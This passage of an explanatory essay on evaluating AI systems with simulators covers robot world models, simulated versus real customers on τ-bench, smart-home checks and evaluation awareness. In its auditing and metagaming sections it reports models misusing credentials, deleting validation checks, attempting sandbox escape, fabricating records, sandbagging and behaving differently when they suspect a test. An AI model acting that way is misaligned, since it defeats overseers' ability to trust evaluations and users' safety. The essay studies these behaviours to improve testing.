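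Tests of language models can also rank the models correctly but get the rates wrong. OpenAI compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings with how they behaved in similar situations in real coding work. According to Infobae's news report on the study, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. But according to OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. The researchers matched the test and real cases only approximately.

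### How much eight policies can show

RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 comes from thousands of simulated runs but only eight policies. More runs make each policy's score more precise, but the number of policies limits our confidence that the relationship will hold for other policies.

A standard way to estimate this uncertainty is to convert the correlation to z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). We then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to get a 95% interval. For r = 0.989 and n = 8 policies, the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.998, which is still a strong result.

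Intervals are much wider with five policies. Ctrl-World scored 0.986 on WorldArena, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.999. Another simulator, RoboScape, scored 0.863, with an interval from slightly below zero to 0.99. WorldArena's results therefore don't show which of its better simulators is best.

Even these intervals understate the uncertainty, because the method assumes the policies are a random sample of those the evaluator will want to test. The five WorldArena policies are versions of a single model, and different errors in the video might help or hurt another kind of policy.

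### When the policies are close in quality

A high correlation is easier to get when the policies' real success rates differ a lot. Suppose each simulated success rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the real success rates have a standard deviation of 28 points, the correlation will be about 0.98. If they have a standard deviation of only 3 points, it will be about 0.51.

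This simulator would correctly order two policies 99.8% of the time if they are 20 points apart, but only 61% of the time if they are 2 points apart. More simulated runs wouldn't help because the error comes from the simulator itself.

Developers often need to compare a new version with a slightly older one, and a validation study that includes very weak policies can make a simulator look better suited to this than it is. MMRV has a similar weakness. If a simulator swaps two policies with real success rates of 80% and 82%, the MMRV for that pair is only 0.02, even though the developer would pick the worse policy.

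The mistake would at least be small, since the developer would lose only 2 points of success. Results may also be better than the example suggests, because two versions of the same policy probably move in similar ways and run into the same simulator errors, which would largely cancel in a comparison. To find out whether they do, evaluators would have to test the simulator on policies as similar to each other as the ones they want to compare. They would also need to check that its errors don't grow as policies improve, since that could reverse the order of the best candidates.

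### Finding faults

A simulator can show that a fault exists by producing a single case that engineers can confirm. The Veo team searched for such cases by adding hazards to images of a robot's workspace. They kept scenarios where the danger depended on both the image and the instruction, and where they had to run the policy to see whether it would act safely.

In one scenario, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it. The team then recreated the scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. Without that step, they could not have been sure that the fault was in the policy rather than the video.

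Testers of software agents can have a language model imitate the agent's tools. In ToolEmu (Ruan et al., 2023), GPT-4 read a tool's description and wrote the responses that an agent would get from it. This let the researchers test agents with high-stakes tools, such as banking software, without building the tools or risking real money. They also made a version that set up situations in which the agent was likely to cause harm. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified could happen with real tools, so nearly a third were false alarms. OpenAI's tool simulator for coding agents also has a language model imitate the tools, but the model can draw on recorded responses and a copy of the code.

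### Auditing agents

Developers now use AI agents to run the whole search. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay by an Anthropic researcher, describes a common arrangement with three models. An auditor model receives a scenario to investigate, such as one where the target model can prevent an imminent shutdown only by harming people. The auditor then tries to get the target to misbehave, and a third model judges the transcript.

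Anthropic's main tool for this is Petri, which it released in October 2025. Anthropic first ran it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, and cooperation with harmful requests. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests more realistic.

Petri 3.0 followed in May 2026. An add-on called Dish can run the tests with the system prompt and surrounding software the model would have in real use. Anthropic also connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

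OpenAI gives its auditors a lot of computing power and lets them change both the task and the environment. They adjust each attempt based on how the model responded to the last one. In its December 2026 post, OpenAI reports that auditors found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and removing validation checks that blocked them. Models also tried to escape a sandbox to recover lost data, and made up replacement records without telling the user.

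A transcript like this is direct evidence about the model, because the real model produced those actions in response to those inputs. It is weaker evidence about how the model will behave in deployment, because users may never create that situation, or the model may have detected that it was artificial.

### Why the number of finds is not a rate

Auditors look for situations in which the model misbehaves, so the situations they try are very different from ordinary use. Reweighting can't correct for this, because nobody knows how common an invented situation is in deployment.

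How many faults an auditor finds also depends on effort, even when the model stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in one in 10,000 of the situations that an auditor might try. An auditor that makes 1,000 independent attempts has about a 10% chance of finding the fault, and one that makes 20,000 has an 86% chance. An auditor that learns from its failures could find it in far fewer attempts.

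OpenAI acknowledges this, according to *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), РБК-Украина's news report on the company's post. РБК-Украина explains that the results depend on the auditors' methods, access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use. The same applies when an audit finds nothing, since a better auditor might have found a problem.

Audits can still help to rank models if the same auditor tests each one with the same budget. *Alignment is not solved* calls automated auditing the best overall measure of alignment available, though a very imperfect one. But an auditor that adapts to each model gives different models different tests, so their results are less comparable. When OpenAI finds a gap in its existing tests through audits, it confirms the finding and builds a fixed set of tests around it, which it can run on every model.

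### Making decisions without a rate

The decision to release a system often depends on its failure rate. The best of eight robot policies may still drop too many plates. Failure rates also help engineers decide which of a hundred faults to fix first, and whether a fix is worth its side effects. Requiring a coding agent to ask permission before every use of a credential would make it safer, but the interruptions may not be worth it if misuse is extremely rare.

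For many faults, though, engineers can act without knowing the rate. For example, they can teach a robot to check for scissors on laptops before they know how often people leave them there. If a fault could do serious harm and is easy to fix, the engineers would make the same decision at almost any plausible rate. They can then rerun the scenario to see whether the fix worked, and search for variations in case it covers only the original example.

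A ranking can also support a release decision if developers already know how the current system performs. Suppose the customer-service company has graded enough real conversations to know that its current agent misbehaves in 0.29% of cases, and considers this acceptable. If a new agent misbehaves half as often in the same simulated cases, the company has a reasonable argument for releasing it, even if both simulated rates are wrong. The argument fails if the simulator's errors favour the new agent, or if the new agent has a serious fault that none of the simulated cases trigger.

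Some decisions do require an absolute number, for example when a customer's contract requires a robot to succeed 95% of the time. A policy can be the best available and still miss that standard. The developer would need real trials, either alone or paired with simulated trials to correct the simulator's estimate.

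## The case for requiring a check against real users and devices

An agent that completes a task with a simulated customer has shown that it can handle that simulated customer. Zhou and colleagues argue that claims about real people need separate evidence from real people. On this view, each kind of claim also needs its own check. For example, a test can show that customers receive the correct refund without showing that they are satisfied.

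People who hold this view still use simulators to compare designs and try out ideas.

### How τ-bench works

Much of the evidence comes from τ-bench, the customer-service test that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built at the company Sierra. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and each task has four parts:

- A database holds invented customers with their orders or reservations. The agent can read and change it only through a fixed set of software tools.
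- A written policy tells the agent what it may do. In the retail setting, for instance, a customer can exchange items from a delivered order only once.
- The simulated customer follows an instruction that the agent cannot see. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only one of these is possible, she wants whichever saves the most money.
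- When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the one correct final state. It also searches the agent's messages for any information the customer needed, such as the two amounts she could save.

The agent's score for the task is:

reward = (1 if the database is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if the agent gave the information, otherwise 0)

The check is quick and objective, but an agent can get a reward of 1 and still break the policy, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. The check also needs a single correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions until they saw no ambiguity left, though real customers are often less clear about what they want.

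Yao and colleagues knew that the simulated customers in their benchmark, τ-bench, sometimes reasoned badly or accepted the wrong item without checking it. They argued that real customers also differ in skill and knowledge, and that agents should be able to handle them all. This is a good reason to include imperfect customers in a test. But the agent's success rate depends on how common each imperfection is, and τ-bench was not built to match the proportions among real customers.

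### Replacing the simulated customer with people

Zhou and colleagues kept the agent, GPT-5.2, the same and changed only the customer. Three groups of paid participants each covered all 165 tasks, and 31 language models played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human behaviour. Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models had trouble following the instructions, not because they were more realistic.

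They found four differences in behaviour:

- Style. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, and GPT-4o did so in 1%. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages and people in 15%.
- Information. Simulated customers offered more details, and offered them earlier. In one return task, GPT-4o explained itself in full sentences and finished in three turns, while a person typed fragments and needed eight.
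- Clarification. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as people. UserLM-8B, one of the specially trained models, did so in only 3% and sounded certain about ten times as often as people.
- Reactions to errors. When the agent opened the wrong reservation, a person bluntly repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else. GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of messages and people in 8.4%. The researchers searched all the messages for typical phrases, so these figures include some changes that didn't follow an error.

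A similar difference appears outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared 146 people with simulated users on planning trips, recipes, gifts or a course of study. People tended to work through a plan step by step. The simulated users more often asked for the whole plan at once, except when choosing gifts.

### The User-Sim Index

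Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index:

index = [style + information + clarification + reactions + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + rating agreement] / 6

The first four scores compare how often people and the simulator do certain things. If people do something at rate H and the simulator does it at rate M, the score for that behaviour is 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H). For GPT-4o's politeness, this gives 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The calibration error compares the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. Rating agreement measures how closely the model's ratings of a conversation match those of the person who took part in it.

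The table shows the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, and one that did much worse. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with one another.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
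| 100 × (1 − calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Rating agreement | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks 28th of the 31 simulators on the index because it doesn't write like a customer. Yet the agent's success rates with it differed from the human rates by about as much as the rates for two groups of people differed from each other. A developer who wants only a success rate might reasonably choose it over DeepSeek-V3.1. Four of the index's six parts measure conversational behaviour, so a developer can't tell from the overall score which simulator is best for a particular purpose. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

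After each conversation, participants answered a survey about the agent, and language models rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than the participants' by 55% of the scale's range for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than participants about whether the agent had completed the task.

τ-bench's own reward also disagreed with the participants. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0. They considered it a failure, or only a partial success, in 33% of those that received a reward of 1. Some participants may have misunderstood what the agent had done. But a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied will have to ask them.

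### Do better models make better simulated users?

Better language models may not solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. More capable models were more faithful simulators within OpenAI's GPT series, but the researchers found no reliable relationship among the other models. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7 on the index, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

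Newer models have different faults when they simulate users. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, examined real chatbot conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Among the users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A version of GPT-6 called Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

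Luna's replies depended on whether the assistant was right. It sometimes even argued against the opinion of the user it was playing after the assistant had agreed with it. Claude Opus 5.5 reacted more strongly to challenges than to endorsements, as people do, but it pushed back about twice as often as people did. A language model from the same family as Luna judged all these replies, so the exact rates are uncertain.

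Simulated customers were too agreeable in Zhou and colleagues' study, but most of the simulated users in Huang's study disagreed too often. Because simulated users don't all err in the same direction, developers can't correct for their errors with a standard adjustment.

Better instructions can make simulated customers seem more human. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026), 20 people read customer-service transcripts and judged whether the customer was human. They judged 80.4% of simulated customers with specially generated personas to be human, compared with 80.0% of real people and 46.5% of standard simulated customers. However, an agent might still succeed more often with these improved simulated customers than with real ones.

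Zhou and colleagues found that making a simulated user more realistic on one measure can make it less realistic on another. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. They tried only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so another prompt might do better.

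### Calibration error between simulated and real users

Zhou and colleagues adapted their calibration error from Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*. "Calibration" here means agreement between success rates, not adjusting a simulator's settings. The method sorts tasks by difficulty and compares the rates at each level:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

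Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at difficulty level i. Suppose the customer-service company gets these results:

| Difficulty | Share of conversations | Success with simulated customers | Success with people | Share × difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 86% | 2 points |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 40% | 6 points |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 35% | 5 points |

The calibration error is 2 + 6 + 5 = 13 points. The overall success rates differ by only 3 points, at 65% with simulated customers and 62% with people, because the simulator is too easy on medium tasks and too hard on difficult ones, and these errors partly cancel. If the company later receives more medium cases, its overall estimate will become less accurate.

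The calibration error doesn't show whether the simulator is too easy or too hard. It also adds up chance differences, which would partly cancel in an overall average, so even a perfect simulator would rarely score zero. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the groups of people had a calibration error of about 8 points when compared with each other.

### Different users, different errors

Seshadri and colleagues used GPT-4o as the agent throughout. They first tested how much the choice of simulated customer affects the agent's score, using all 115 retail tasks. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, a difference of about nine points with the same agent. The newer model may be a more capable customer, or it may have seen τ-bench during its training.

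They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To choose the set, the researchers had run each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five.

For participants in the United States, the calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

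Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to how the researchers chose them. A task that the agent completes 31% of the time has a 16% chance of failing five times in a row, so a few of the "impossible" tasks may have been only difficult. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over all their simulators when they rated each task's difficulty.

The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50%, which is close to the average for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second.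 Among people aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

Simulated customers can also mislead engineers about why an agent fails. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated customers but only 24% of those with people, where the user was more often the cause. Engineers who saw only the simulated failures might try to improve the agent's accuracy when it more urgently needs to handle misunderstandings.

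Telling the simulated customer to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English, so one simulated customer may not be able to represent both groups well.

### Limits of the human studies

Both studies use one benchmark, τ-bench, and each tests only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found a similar ranking of simulators, but they didn't recruit people to talk to it. The benchmark also has known errors in its tasks and scoring, which could affect the exact success rates.

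Perhaps more importantly, the participants were playing a role, so a person paid to return an air purifier couldn't decide that returning it was too much trouble.

In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) studied people making real decisions in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model a real conversation up to a certain point, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the one the customer actually wrote.

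The simulated messages showed about the right level of interest for people who later bought the service, but too much for people who didn't. The non-buyers resisted the sale in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones. A real customer might write that they were busy, while the simulated one asked about the price.

Telling the model that it could lose interest nearly corrected the average, but it then showed too little interest when playing people who did buy. The study covers one service in one country, and a language model classified the messages. Still, a test with paid role-players would miss this problem, because role-players are told what to want.

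Role-playing can nonetheless reveal serious problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios. Working alone, three language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who used a search engine or another method of their choice. Those using the models often left out important symptoms or didn't act on a correct suggestion.

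Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, who did better than the real people. The simulated results only weakly predicted the human ones. The models tested are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer would need to test them with people to find out whether that solves the problem. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with human users before any public release in healthcare.

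### Checking a simulated home against a real one

Errors in simulated devices can be just as hard to notice. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe checking smart-home simulators by running the same scenario in the simulator and in a real home, and using an independent sensor to see what actually happened. For lights, the sensor is a camera, and they first confirm that it can tell whether the lamp is on or off in the current lighting.

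All 240 light trials in the main set passed in the simulator. The table shows how often different claims about those trials were false in the real home.

| Claim | False in the real home |
| --- | --- |
| The system has completed the command when it first reports back | 240 of 240 |
| The system reports the correct state at the chosen moment | 20 of 240 |
| The lamp has visibly changed at the chosen moment | 42 of 240 |
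| The lamp ends up in the correct state | 0 of 240 |

All 42 visible failures happened when the lamp was turning off, a quarter of a second or less after the command. The simulator changed the lamp's state too early, and a slightly later check would have found nothing wrong. The researchers chose these short delays deliberately, so 42 out of 240 is not a failure rate for everyday use. A resident might never notice the difference, but it could affect an agent that reads the state immediately to decide what to do next.

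Zhan and colleagues turn each comparison into one of three decisions:

- Clear: the real evidence supports the simulator's pass.
- Abstain: there is no adequate evidence, for example because sunlight prevents the camera from seeing whether the lamp is on. Missing evidence never counts as agreement.
- Escalate: some cases that passed in the simulator failed in reality, so someone needs to investigate before deployment.

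Each decision applies only to a particular claim, delay and installation. For these lamps, the procedure could clear the claim that they eventually turn off and escalate the claim that they turn off within a tenth of a second. For the customer-service company, it might clear the claim that refunds are correct when recruited testers ask for them, and abstain on customers who write in a language none of the testers speak.

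The procedure also worked at two other sites with different equipment. The reported and final states were correct in every trial there because the software waited for the device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras couldn't time changes of less than a second, so the researchers did not judge whether the lamps had visibly changed in time.

### Why agreement between simulators is weak evidence

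A second simulator can miss failures that a real check would catch. Zhan and colleagues ran one on 160 of the light trials. It worked in steps of a tenth of a second and couldn't give a result for the 40 trials with the shortest delay. In the other 120, it agreed with the first simulator every time, but the camera showed that in 21 of them the lamp had not changed in time.

Requiring a trial to pass in both simulators reduced the share of visible failures among the passes from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120). The improvement came only from leaving out the shortest delay, and the second simulator detected none of the failures that the first had missed.

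Adding a simulator reduces the risk of real failures only if it catches some that the others miss. Suppose 10% of cases would fail in reality, and a simulator passes every good case and half of the bad ones. A case that passes then has a 5.3% chance of failing in reality. If a second simulator with the same error rate makes its mistakes independently, a case that passes both has a 2.7% chance. If it misses exactly the same failures as the first, the chance stays at 5.3%, even with ten more simulators like it.

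Simulators often share mistakes. Two programmers may both leave out the brief delay before a lamp goes dark, and developers train most chatbots to be helpful and patient, so they act similarly when simulating customers. Zerhoudi's survey models also shared much of their error. Agreement between simulators can still show that a result doesn't depend on one model or prompt, but disagreement is more informative because at least one simulator must be wrong.

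### Cost, delay and risk

Checking everything with real users and devices would be expensive. In 2024, a τ-bench retail task cost about 61 cents for the agent and the simulated customer together, less than any human participant would cost. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest comparing systems widely in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases.

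Even if this smaller set had only 100 independent conversations, a company could measure a success rate of 64% to within about 9 percentage points. It could then detect a simulator that overestimated the rate by 14 points, but not one that overestimated it by 3. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, so at four per person, 100 conversations would require 25 people and about 16 hours of combined time. The company could also use these conversations to correct its simulated average statistically.

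This also partly answers the objection about delay, since 25 people can take part on the same day. But checking every important group of users takes longer, and Huang's results suggest that changing the model behind the simulated user calls for a new check. A company that updates its agent every week might test each update in simulation and save human tests for larger changes, but its evidence about the small updates would be weaker.

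Some real tests would put people at risk. Zhan and colleagues used lamps because they couldn't safely rehearse the same failure with stove burners. Bean and colleagues used invented illnesses, so nobody's health depended on the chatbot's advice. Tests like these can reveal timing errors or misunderstandings before anyone gets hurt.

But these tests also replace part of deployment with something safer, such as a lamp instead of a burner or a paid participant instead of a patient. By the definition used here, that makes them partly simulations, so someone who applies the strict view consistently can't treat them as the final check either.

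### What staged release can add

In a staged release, a few people use the system before everyone else. They have their own money, health or time at stake and are free to give up, so the developer can study problems that depend on what people want, like the one Chen found. If the developer chooses these first users at random and leaves another random group with the old system, it can also measure the difference the new system makes.

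The results can be misleading if the first users are volunteers, who may be more enthusiastic, patient and skilled than other users. Even a random sample can hide a problem that affects a small group. Suppose the agent succeeds in 39.4% of conversations with a group that accounts for 5% of all conversations, and in 50.6% of conversations with everyone else. The company would need about 3,200 conversations in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it would have to know which customers belonged to the group.

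A developer also learns only about the outcomes it measures. If it checks only whether refunds are correct, it won't notice customers who gave up before asking for a refund. Some harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may not appear until after the first stage ends.

A staged release still exposes its first users to any fault, so it would be a poor way to find out whether an agent leaves a burner on. For faults this dangerous, the developer needs enough evidence from simulators and safer physical tests to justify letting the first real user try the agent.

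## Whether systems behave differently when they recognise a simulation

A physics engine that makes a tabletop too slippery does so for every robot policy, and evaluators can measure the error and allow for it. Evaluation awareness causes a different kind of error, because the system under test may react to the test itself. A new model might recognise a simulated customer that its predecessor took for a real one, and it might then behave better than it would with real customers, or worse, or no differently. Paired trials of the old model may therefore be a poor guide to the error for the new one, even if the simulator hasn't changed.

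*A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes awareness of being tested from ordinary mismatch, where the model takes the test for real use but the test represents the wrong kind of use. Either can make a system behave differently in a test than in use. If simulated customers give up too easily, for example, an agent faces less pressure to misbehave whether or not it thinks they are real. A simulator could also get everything important to the task right and still reveal the test through an irrelevant detail, such as an obviously invented company name.

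### Three things that studies measure

Studies of evaluation awareness measure three different things:

- Detection when asked. Researchers show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use.
- Stated awareness. Researchers search the model's chain of thought for places where it remarks, without being asked, that it may be in a test.
- Change in behaviour. Researchers compare what the model does when it believes it is in a test with what it does otherwise.

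Recognising a test biases an estimate of the deployment rate only if it changes the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, treats recognising a test and acting on it as separate properties. It cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests, and another in which stated awareness had little effect on behaviour.

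### How large the error can be

Suppose awareness is the only difference between the test and deployment. Then:

test rate − deployment rate = (share aware in tests − share aware in deployment) × (rate when aware − rate when unaware)

Suppose a model suspects a test in 70% of test runs and 10% of real use. It misbehaves in 2% of the runs where it suspects a test and 6% of the runs where it doesn't.

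| | Aware runs | Unaware runs | Overall misbehaviour rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests | 70% × 2% | 30% × 6% | 3.2% |
| Deployment | 10% × 2% | 90% × 6% | 5.6% |

The gap is 0.6 × (2% − 6%), or −2.4 percentage points, so the test misses more than 40% of the misbehaviour. The gap would disappear if the model behaved the same in aware and unaware runs, or if aware runs were equally common in testing and in use. The second condition means that the model can recognise the test in some runs without creating a gap.

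Evaluators can't measure how awareness of a simulation changes a model's behaviour just by comparing aware and unaware test runs. A model may suspect a simulation mainly in the cases most likely to elicit misbehaviour. Aware runs could then contain more misbehaviour than unaware ones even if awareness makes the model behave better. To separate the effect of awareness from the effect of the case, researchers have to change whether the model believes it is in a simulation while keeping the case the same.

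### How well models can tell

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made an early attempt to measure how well AI models recognise tests. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use, and asked nine models to tell which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. Two human reviewers scored 0.996 on the agent transcripts. Humans and models both did worse on ordinary chats, where the humans scored 0.81 and the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77.

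All the models guessed "test" too often, so their answers reflected suspicion more than skill at recognising tests. They relied on clues such as formatting and synthetic web pages, and some named the benchmark a task came from. They could also often identify a test's purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 84% of the time when given a list of options, and nearly half the time when answering in its own words.

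Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable their replayed ChatGPT conversations were as tests. GPT-5.2 produced all the transcripts, and separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each one came from a test. Monitors also searched the chain of thought for stated awareness of being tested and for metagaming, meaning reasoning about graders, monitors or rewards that are not part of the task as presented.

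| GPT-5.2's transcripts | Classed as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
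| OpenAI-Proof QA (research questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

Tests for scheming check whether a model secretly works against its developers or users. The 26.8% in that row is an average over 15 tests and comes mostly from one large test, in which the model stated its awareness of being tested 43.7% of the time. The model never stated this awareness in eight of the other tests, although the copies of GPT-5.2 classed at least 99.66% of those transcripts as tests. So a model may write nothing about being tested in a transcript that it would easily identify as a test if asked.

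Many of the clues the judges cited were crude, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. The false alarms in real traffic mostly came from people informally trying out the model or wanting help with schoolwork.

If GPT-5.2 never misbehaved when it suspected a test, the difference between 5.38% and 5.12% would put the replayed misbehaviour rate only about 0.3% above the real rate, in relative terms. That is far smaller than the other errors in the replay method. But this calculation treats a judgement about a finished transcript as the model's belief while writing the reply. It also assumes that suspicion is spread evenly across conversations, and the few that prompt serious misbehaviour could be easier or harder to recognise as tests than the rest.

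Stated awareness doesn't always increase from one release to the next. It was one of the 20 categories that Williams and colleagues forecast for GPT-5.4. The real rate fell from 10.3 per 100,000 ChatGPT replies with GPT-5.2 to 2.2 with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was 2.7. (They used a different grader for these figures, so they don't match the table.)

Replays of coding work are easier to recognise because another model has to generate some of the tool responses. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those responses can reveal the simulation even when the task came from a real user, and that newer models may recognise a simulated environment that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

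### Metagaming

Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, explain that a model can reason about what will earn a reward without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use. It can be wrong about what earns the reward. In one environment, a model given an impossible coding task reasoned about whether hidden tests would catch its workaround. In deployment, a model might follow an instruction only because a monitor could detect a violation.

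That second case matters for the awareness formula. A model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking may behave badly in real use when it thinks nobody is, for example where the customer doesn't allow data to be stored. The relevant belief is then that someone will check what it does, and a model can hold that belief in real use as well as in tests.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked for the origin of this reasoning in the training of OpenAI's o3. During a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, stated awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no such tests. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability tests. The increase also occurred in environments where the length of reasoning barely changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it.

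Incentives seem to matter more. In one environment, researchers told the model that a high score on some questions would prevent its deployment, while in a control version a low score would. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased during training only in the first version, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose, or "sandbag".

Later safety training had mixed effects. On the impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model is under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to be honest or learned to behave well in tests like this without writing down why.

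Williams and colleagues had a monitor rate, from 0 to 100, how strongly metagaming influenced the model's decisions. The average across the scheming tests was 50.5. If transcripts without metagaming scored zero, those with it averaged about 82. But the monitor inferred this influence from the chain of thought, and nobody checked what the model would have done without those thoughts.

### Worse behaviour in tests than in use

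In the OpenAI study mentioned earlier, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models respected warnings less often in a test than in real coding work, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Many researchers worry about the opposite, that models will behave well in tests and badly after release.

Infobae reports that the models said they thought they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. But their success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. This makes sense because a warning in a file can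 look like a planted instruction, which a careful agent should ignore.

Hsu and Arnesen also changed the models' beliefs directly. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised success substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered success. The first result is limited because most runs already showed awareness of the evaluation, so the statement could change the belief only in the rest. The other two results are good evidence that beliefs about a test's purpose can cause large changes in behaviour.

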